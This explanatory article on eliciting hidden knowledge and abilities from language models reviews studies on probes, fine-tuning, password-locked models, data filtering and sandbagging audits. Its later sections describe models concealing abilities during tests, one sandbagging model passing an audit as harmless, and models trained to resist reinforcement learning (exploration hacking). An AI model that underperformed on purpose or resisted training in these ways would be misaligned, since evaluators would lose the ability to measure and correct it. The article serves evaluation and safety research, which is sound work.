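How often luck would produce this result depends on the number of different wrong answers. A random ranking would put a single correct answer first one time in five if there were four wrong answers, as in the Volvo example, but only about one time in 100 if there were 100. A thousand attempts at naming an obscure person's spouse should usually produce dozens of different names, so luck probably accounts for only a small part of the 9%.

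Someone testing a model by sampling would miss these answers. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe scored highest raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7% on average. When the correct answer was always among the candidates, accuracy reached 32.0%. Li and Liu's "accessible support" would exclude these answers for any number of samples near 1,000, even though the activations contain some information about them.

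### Why stored facts fail to come out

A model can learn a fact without learning to give it in response to every kind of question. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) separated the two by training models in stages. In the first stage, one model trained on facts about invented countries written only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B." Another trained on the same statements and on the same facts in four other forms, such as "Capital of A: B." In the second stage, both models learned 1,000 new capitals from statements alone.

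The table shows how often Pythia-410M, a small model, then gave the right capital. None of the last three forms had appeared in either stage.

| Request | First stage: statements only | First stage: five forms |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of X is" | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| "- Capital of X:" | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| "The capital of X:" | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| "X's capital is" | 3.9% | 16.5% |

Both models had learned the new capitals equally well, but someone testing with only the second form would conclude that one knew nearly all of them and the other none. The weaker model's score stayed at zero even after four times as much training on the statements.

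Jang and colleagues traced the failure to the model's activations just before the answer. Replacing the activations from a failing request with those from a successful one raised accuracy from 0% to 96.3%. Activations from a request about a different country's capital worked almost as well (95.1%), so they can't have contained the answer. They seem to have put the model into a state in which it gives the fact it has stored.

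A variation with wrong answers in the first stage distinguishes elicitation from teaching even better. That training set paired every country with another country's capital. The model then learned the new capitals correctly from statements, as before. Its accuracy on the second and third forms averaged 68.1%, compared with 1.2% after statements alone and 98.5% after all five forms with correct answers. Even training on currencies gave 94.4%. The first stage contained nothing true about the tested capitals, so it must have taught the model how to respond to a form of request.

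These experiments taught the forms before the facts, while elicitation experiments train a model on facts it already has. These experiments also used small models and artificial data. Larger models have seen far more kinds of request, and even Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 60.3% of the list-style requests without help. A current model is therefore less likely to fail completely, as Pythia did, though unusual formats may still cause such a failure.

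Some stored facts are much harder to recover. As described earlier, fine-tuning recovered few facts from the invented biographies in *Physics of Language Models* when a model had been trained on a single wording of each one, but nearly all when it had been trained on five shuffled versions. Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to find out why. When the biographies had a single wording, a probe placed just after the birth date could identify the person's employer only about 1% of the time, while a probe placed just before the employer's name succeeded almost every time.

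The model had learned to produce the employer after a particular series of sentences, so the person's name alone, which is all a question gives, was not enough to retrieve it. The only detail that fine-tuning recovered fairly often (33%) was the birth date, which came right after the name in every biography. With five shuffled versions of each biography, the probe could read all six details near the start of the text. Fine-tuning then only had to connect the question to information the model already recalled from the name.

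None of the fine-tuning Allen-Zhu and Li tried recovered the facts from models that had seen each fact in only one wording, even when they adjusted all the weights. In Jang and colleagues' models, changing the activations at one point recovered the facts. A positive result on held-out facts therefore shows that the model stored them in a usable way.

Real pretraining data describe famous people in varied ways, much like the five shuffled versions, but describe obscure people more like the single wording. This lack of variety may be less of a problem than it sounds, because when Allen-Zhu and Li included several biographies for only some people, the model also became much better at answering questions about the others.

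### Facts that a model half knows

Most of the facts that fine-tuning recovers seem to be facts the untuned model already sometimes gets right. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) had untuned models complete facts about places, sampling ten completions for each of 21 wordings. They sorted the facts by how often the completions were right, then fine-tuned the models on 1,920 of them and tested on others. They repeated this with five training sets, each made up of facts that the untuned models got right at a different rate, so the table gives ranges.

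| Share of the untuned model's completions that were right | Llama 3 8B after fine-tuning | Llama 3 70B after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1–2% | 1–4% |
| Up to a quarter | 16–40% | 23–44% |
| A quarter to a half | 55–76% | 47–72% |
| A half to three-quarters | 71–86% | 58–81% |
| More than three-quarters | 83–93% | 72–90% |

In the first row, where none of the sampled completions was right, the tuned model almost always failed too. In the second row, where the untuned model was right at most a quarter of the time, the best training set raised the accuracy of a single answer to about 40%. So fine-tuning made the model more reliable on some facts it already got right occasionally, but it recovered almost none that thorough prompting had missed.

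The probe in *Inside-Out* picked out some correct answers that 1,000 samples had missed, so some of the facts in the first row may be present in the model. But a probe only has to recognize the right answer when it is given, while the fine-tuned model has to produce it.

In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) asked whether a model also learns facts faster if it already partly knows them. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the codes for 800 medical terms, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia (poor coordination). They counted a term as latent knowledge if at least one of 50 samples taken before training gave the right code. A lucky guess is very unlikely because the full list has almost 19,000 codes.

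| | Latent knowledge | No sign of it |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn a code | 2.9 epochs | 11.4 epochs |
| Codes learned by epoch 20 | 98.4% | 69.7% |

The paper's discussion gives the final figures as 100% and 60% instead, but the difference is in the same direction. The model also learned terms faster when it had more latent knowledge of them. Terms for which at least a tenth of the samples were correct took 1.0 epoch on average, while those with fewer correct samples took 3.4. The advantage remained after the researchers allowed for how often the terms and codes appear in medical papers.

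This supports the idea behind excess description length, that a model needs less information from its labels when it already has part of the answer. But learning speed alone would be a poor test of whether a particular fact was latent. The overall success rate of 71.9% implies that only about 60 of the 800 terms showed latent knowledge. Roughly 500 others that showed no sign of it were also correct by the end. A high score on facts from the training set therefore mostly reflects what the model learned during fine-tuning.

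The test on new facts gave a very different result. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi trained the model on the codes of 400 terms from a list used in genetics and tested it on 400 others. Of the 379 test terms that the model got wrong before training, it got 22 (5.8%) right at some point during the 20 epochs. Nearly all of these were among the 40 terms with latent knowledge, so the model gave the correct code for about half of those 40 terms and almost none of the rest.

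Training also made the model forget some codes. Of the 43 it knew at the start, across the training and test lists, it got 24 wrong at some point, mostly for terms outside the training set. On the 400 test terms, the gains and losses may have roughly cancelled out, so comparing overall accuracy could have hidden both.

### Fine-tuning that adds facts

Fine-tuning can teach a model new facts, but the model learns them slowly and can become less accurate on other facts. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) varied the share of training examples that contained facts new to the model. The model took much longer to learn these examples than ones that agreed with what it already knew. As it learned them, its false answers to other questions increased roughly linearly.

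Fine-tuning even on true facts that the model saw in pretraining can reduce its accuracy if it knows them poorly. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, found that training on lesser-known facts lowered accuracy on other questions by 5–10%. They argue that such training leads the model to ignore the name in a question and give a generic answer. For example, a model trained on the occupations of obscure people might learn to answer "politician", and may then give the same answer for people whose occupation it knows.

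Later research has looked at how fine-tuning on new facts causes errors about other facts. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes work in which newly learned answers became more probable even in unrelated contexts. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) attributes most of the errors to interference between similar facts. After learning that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece, a model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Answers about real cities were unaffected when the invented place had a name unlike a city's, such as Loc_fcfb42. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) lists studies that also found more false statements in long answers.

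If the model doesn't know the facts in $T$, training on them may lower its accuracy on $V$, and the tester may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't know the facts in $V$. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3 8B averaged 57.5% accuracy on held-out facts after training on facts it had previously completed correctly a quarter to half of the time, but only 45.5% after training on facts it had never completed correctly.

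Using more training data can also lower accuracy. The models did best with 240 training facts, and increasing that to 1,920 lowered accuracy by as much as 14 points. Much of the loss was reversible. Undoing up to 90% of the changes to the weights did not reduce accuracy, and sometimes raised it by more than ten points. A tester who wants to recover facts should therefore start by training on a few hundred fairly familiar ones.

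### Fine-tuning that obscures facts

A fine-tuned model can also appear to have forgotten facts it still has. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on medical multiple-choice questions. Its score on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz with free-form answers, fell from 65.0% to 44.0%, while its scores on multiple-choice tests in other subjects hardly changed. Because these tests covered different facts, they also tested the same facts in both formats. The free-form score fell from 63.1% to 43.8%, but the multiple-choice score stayed about the same.

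They then read 300 answers that had been right before training but were marked wrong afterwards. In 77.3% of them, the problem was length or format. TriviaQA's strict scoring requires an exact match, and the medical training had taught the model to add explanations. Putting four solved examples in the prompt recovered 90% of the 300 answers.

So most of the apparent forgetting was a change in how the model answered, although some answers were wrong. Chen and colleagues report a more lenient score, based on overlapping words, which fell by 14 points, compared with 21 for exact matching. Exact matching can also exaggerate a gain. If an untuned model replies in full sentences and a tuned one was trained to reply with just a name, exact matching will show a large elicitation gap even if both encode the same facts.

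Prompts can also narrow the differences between models tuned on different facts. Gong, Huang and Liang (2025), in *From Parameters to Prompts*, fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on facts it knew and another on facts it did not know. On new questions of the same kind, the first copy scored 40.3% and the second 28.3%. Adding solved examples to the prompt raised the scores to 43.5% and 41.6%, which shrank the gap from 12 points to about 2. Training on unfamiliar facts had mostly made the tested facts harder to retrieve.

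The researchers picked whichever of three prompt sets worked best for the weaker model, which makes the gap look a little smaller than it is. The result did not hold on every test. On MMLU exam questions, solved examples improved both copies but widened the gap from about 3 points to 13. On written biographies, the examples barely changed the gap.

Testers usually measure an elicitation gap by trying many prompts on the untuned model but only one on the tuned model. This sensibly guards against overstating the gain, but a low score for the tuned model may then only mean that the prompt did not suit it. Testers should also give the tuned model a few solved examples before concluding that fine-tuning failed to recover something.

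## Hidden abilities with a known answer, and what a failed attempt shows

Fine-tuning recovers some stored facts and misses others, but with an ordinary model nobody knows how many it missed. Researchers therefore build models whose abilities they know in advance. They train some to conceal an ability and pretrain others on data with a subject removed, so that those models never learn it. A reliable test should quickly recover the concealed ability and find little knowledge of the removed subject.

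### Password-locked models

A password-locked model answers well only when its prompt contains a password, and otherwise imitates a much weaker model. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues built such models and then fine-tuned them without the password on demonstrations (problems with good answers). The models' scores with the password showed how much ability there was to recover.

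| Task | Problems | Demonstrations that recovered most of the hidden ability |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | often one |
| Mathematics | 12,500 | often one |
| Explaining the mistake in a piece of code | 3,726 | a few, but a large gap remained |
| MMLU exam questions | 15,439 | a few hundred |

On the three tasks with long answers, 512 demonstrations were not much better than four.

The gap in the third row probably comes from the demonstrations. The hidden ability to explain mistakes came from reinforcement learning and was better than what supervised training on the reference explanations could produce. Training on explanations from the strong model itself brought the score very close to the one with the password. On other tasks, poor demonstrations also limited recovery. Training on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, raised the locked models above Llama 7B's own level but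 often left them far below their score with the password, and adding more of these answers did not help.

Training also restored the ability on problems that the demonstrations did not cover. Training on one area of mathematics restored the others completely, and training on code or mathematics alone raised scores on both. On MMLU, the effect varied by subject. Recovery extended to other areas even when each area had its own password, although those locks were weaker to begin with. A set of 512 problems from one exam subject could hardly teach a model the other subjects, so this recovery is evidence similar to success on held-out facts.

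Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which testers can use when they can check answers but can't write them. In one version, the model answered 640 problems, trained on its 64 best answers and repeated the process 50 times. This recovered most of the ability on code and on explaining mistakes, but only if the locked model was already right often enough. On mathematics, the locked model imitated such a weak model that it gave few correct answers to reinforce. The researchers had trouble getting PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method, to work at all.

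Real hidden abilities may be harder to recover than these. The researchers added the locks by fine-tuning, which may change a model only superficially, so in a toy task they also trained small models with the lock in place from the start. These took two to four times as many examples to unlock. The locks also seem to have been a little fragile, because on two of the four main tasks, training on the weak model's own poor answers slightly raised the score. In most cases, the researchers had first trained the strong version on the task, which may have made the ability easier to recover than one learned only in pretraining.

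### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning compared

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues compared fine-tuning with prompting and with activation steering, which changes a model's activations as it runs but not its weights. They tested ordinary password-locked models and a second type designed to be harder to unlock. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability in both types, while steering failed. On code generation, only fine-tuning recovered it from the more resistant type. Combining techniques seemed to help, and they recommend fine-tuning whenever testers have the access to do it.

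The testers in these experiments knew there was something to find. Taylor, Black and colleagues removed that advantage in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study by the AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the research organization FAR.AI. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests, and another team had to work out which two. The second team first spent up to 160 hours of work on prompting, reading transcripts and using probes, and classified one of the five models correctly. Prompting misled the team because unrelated text, such as Bible verses, could raise an ordinary model's score as much as a sandbagging model's.

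Once allowed to train the models, the testers fine-tuned each one on a single correct demonstration from a stronger model, repeating it many times and keeping the version that scored best. This recovered the full ability of both sandbagging models, although the researchers confirmed it for one of them only after the game. That model underperformed on only one test, a set of computer-security puzzles that required software tools. The testers had run out of time to set up training for tasks with tools, so they had trained it on other tasks. This had no effect on its performance on the puzzles, and they judged the model harmless.

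This need not contradict the finding of recovery spreading between subjects in password-locked models, because those models underperformed in every subject. Training penalizes wrong answers, so if a model already does its best on the training tasks, training doesn't push it to stop concealing its abilities elsewhere.

Ordinary models also improved. One gained 10 points on difficult science questions after a single demonstration, and another gained 10 on a set of reasoning tasks. A 10-point gain from one example may therefore reflect an ordinary elicitation gap rather than concealment. Taylor and colleagues conclude that concealment is easier to remove than to detect.

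Some of the gains came from teaching the models something new rather than eliciting what they already knew. In tic-tac-toe, fine-tuning on one demonstration brought most models close to a perfect record, because the opponent always played the same way and the model could win by repeating the moves it had seen. The player who goes first has at most 9 × 7 × 5 × 3 = 945 possible sequences of moves, so the demonstration had to supply less than 10 bits of information.

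The size of a gain can also mislead. On the security puzzles, the password raised the sandbagging model's score by 13 points, but one demonstration raised it by 35. Undoing the concealment can account for at most 13 of those 35 points. The rest must come from something the password did not unlock, possibly a better way of using the tools that the demonstration either taught or drew out.

### When the knowledge was never there

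O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied the opposite case in *Deep Ignorance*. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters, some of them on data from which they had removed documents related to hazardous areas of biology, about 8% of the collection. They then compared these filtered models with an unfiltered one on multiple-choice questions.

Shortcuts affected this test too. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, and three other models could all answer 405 of the questions correctly without seeing the question text. O'Brien and colleagues removed those 405, leaving 868.

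They also considered whether the filtered models had learned the answers but had less training on the multiple-choice format, since filtering had removed some material in that format. To check, they fine-tuned a filtered and an unfiltered model on 98,764 exam questions from which they had removed the hazardous topics.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.6% | 45.6% |
| Filtered | 33.9% | 35.8% |
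| Guessing | 25% | 25% |

Both improved by about two points, and the gap between them remained. In the password-locked models, a few hundred multiple-choice questions restored most of the hidden performance. If the filtered model had only been failing to show its knowledge, nearly 100,000 questions should have closed much more of the gap.

Even before this training, the filtered model had nearly half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. But the filtered models did no better than chance on a version of the test that scored each answer separately, which kept them from comparing the options. Much of the remaining advantage therefore probably came from eliminating unlikely options.

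Training on unrelated text distinguished missing knowledge from hidden knowledge even more clearly. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on general Wikipedia articles, which contained little relevant biology and so could restore only what was still in the weights. An unfiltered model whose biology knowledge they had suppressed after pretraining soon regained it, while the filtered models' scores did not change. The filtered models did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, which suggests that they could use the facts but had not learned them.

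A filtered model can learn the subject if someone trains it on the missing material. O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on about 300 million tokens of such biology text and found substantial resistance throughout the 10,000 steps, which is more than ten times as much training as earlier safeguards had withstood.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, removing biology in several ways. They then measured how much biology text it took to fine-tune each model until it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model.

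| How the researchers removed biology | Biology text needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after ordinary pretraining | 13 million tokens |
| Leaving out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Leaving out medicine, chemistry and environment too | 92 million tokens |
| Confining biology to certain weights and then deleting them | 92 million tokens |

The first model needed about a seventh as much text as the last two, presumably because most of its biology knowledge was still in the weights. This fits the high recovery rates Deeb and Roger found for unlearned facts.

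*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) filtered medical content out of the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters.

The unlearned model started out worse at predicting medical text than the filtered models, but it improved almost as soon as fine-tuning began. To catch up with an unfiltered model, a model whose filter had removed whole documents needed 1.5 times as much text as the unlearned one, and a model whose filter had removed individual medical words and phrases needed 13 times as much. The speed of recovery was therefore a better guide to what the weights still contained than the starting score.

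The small factor for whole documents suggests that those models had still learned some medicine from passages in other documents. Rathi and Radford mention a similar case, in which GPT-2 picked up basic French from phrases scattered through English pages. They also found that larger models needed less fine-tuning to catch up, relative to the size of their pretraining. If better models learn missing material faster, quick success in fine-tuning will become weaker evidence that a model already had the knowledge.

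### When a failed run shows absence

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out the reasoning a tester needs to conclude that a model lacks an ability when fine-tuning brings no improvement. A model that underperforms on the test probably also underperforms on similar training tasks. Training tends to remove this underperformance because it raises the loss or lowers the reward. The score after training should then be close to the best the model can do, so a low score means that it lacks the ability.

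How much a failure proves depends on how often the method works when the ability is present. Let $h$ be the probability, before the test, that the model has the ability. Let $r$ be the chance that fine-tuning recovers an ability that is there, and $t$ the chance that it teaches one that is not. After a failed run, the probability that the ability is present is

$$P(\text{present} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{h(1-r)}{h(1-r) + (1-h)(1-t)}.$$

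Suppose $h$ is 50% and $t$ is 10%. If fine-tuning recovers 95% of hidden abilities, a failed attempt lowers the probability of a hidden ability from 50% to about 5%. If it recovers only 60%, the probability falls to 31%, which is too high to be reassuring when the ability is dangerous.

Nobody has a good estimate of $r$ for abilities that researchers did not hide themselves, and even for artificial cases the samples are small. Fine-tuning recovered the hidden abilities of both sandbagging models in the main auditing game, but two successes out of two are compatible with a true rate as low as 22% at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a failed run would lower the probability that a model has a hidden ability only from 50% to 46%. The password-locked models make so low a rate unlikely for simple locks, but they cannot show how often fine-tuning recovers abilities hidden for other reasons.

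The argument depends on good labels or demonstrations. The results with Llama 7B's answers show that weak labels can hold a model below its real level, and Redwood Research points out that human demonstrations can do the same. A model may do a task best in a way that no person would. On one set of AI research tasks, for example, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts. Training such an agent to work like a person could make it worse. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem if the grader can recognize a good result, but the model has to produce one first.

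Fine-tuning also needs enough data, and the data must resemble the test. Someone who tried only eight demonstrations on the locked MMLU models would have missed most of their hidden ability. Redwood Research gives the example of ten dangerous tasks split evenly between training and testing. If a model underperforms only at colluding with other models, and that task falls in the test half, training never penalizes the underperformance. This problem occurred in the auditing game, where a sandbagging model passed as harmless.

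A score that doesn't improve after fine-tuning may only mean that the learning rate was wrong. Taylor and colleagues also trained their models to stop refusing requests, a method that had recovered hidden abilities in earlier studies. It recovered nothing in theirs and lowered most scores, even after they tried other settings. Testers can check their procedure by locking the same ability in a copy of a model known to have it, then trying to recover it. If the procedure fails on the locked copy, its failure on the model under test is little evidence that the ability is missing. Success on the copy is encouraging, although a deliberate lock may be easier to undo than whatever suppresses an ability in an ordinary model.

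Finally, the model must not resist the training. Reinforcement learning is more vulnerable to resistance than supervised fine-tuning because the model produces its own training data, and training cannot reward an answer the model never tries. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) successfully trained models to resist reinforcement learning in this way, but supervised fine-tuning on ordinary examples quickly recovered the ability. Redwood Research also discusses models that might interfere with supervised training, but considers this speculative and thinks it would require very advanced abilities. It worries more about mundane failures, such as too few demonstrations.

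The fine-tuning of GPT-3.5-turbo on pairs of research ideas, which produced a small gain, comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. The 6,000 labels contained errors, but they were good enough for GPT-4.1 to learn from, and there were many more of them than the locked MMLU models had needed. The test pairs were of the same kind as the training pairs, and there is no reason to suspect resistance. The small gain is therefore decent evidence that GPT-3.5-turbo had no hidden ability to predict which idea would win.

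The relevant information may still have been in the weights, since fine-tuning also failed on the invented biographies that models had stored in a single wording. Even a careful run that fails shows only that the model has no knowledge in a form that this kind of training can use. That may be enough for safety. Redwood Research asks whether the score after training is at least as high as any the model will reach in use, and knowledge that nothing can elicit does not affect the answer.

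### Capability tests in practice

By 2023, developers were planning to include fine-tuning in their safety tests. Greenblatt and colleagues discuss an early example from 2024, when Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. They think such a test gives limited reassurance, because their own locked models often still performed well below their real level after learning from a weaker model. By 2026, according to Jang, Falck and colleagues, leading developers were also using reinforcement learning to look for dangerous abilities before releasing new models.

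Redwood Research wrote in a post that if a model is not capable of targeted sandbagging, its developer can use a simpler test, which is to prompt a "helpful-only" version trained to follow instructions without refusing. Redwood judged that models at the time lacked this capability. That is now less safe to assume, since Jang, Falck and colleagues found that current leading models sometimes reason about holding back during training when they have enough information about their situation.

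Taylor and colleagues advise developers to fine-tune models on examples of the test task, whether or not they suspect sandbagging. This avoids having to identify which models are sandbagging, and a few demonstrations may be enough. However, they warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of their own goals or reasoning.

For models with downloadable weights, testers also have to consider what abilities outsiders could add. Redwood Research treats this as a separate question, in which testers act as people who might modify the model would. It then matters less whether fine-tuning elicits a dangerous ability or teaches it than how much data, skill and money it takes. O'Brien and colleagues note that 10,000 steps of training is not much in absolute terms, and that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect getting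 good training data to be harder than running the extra steps.
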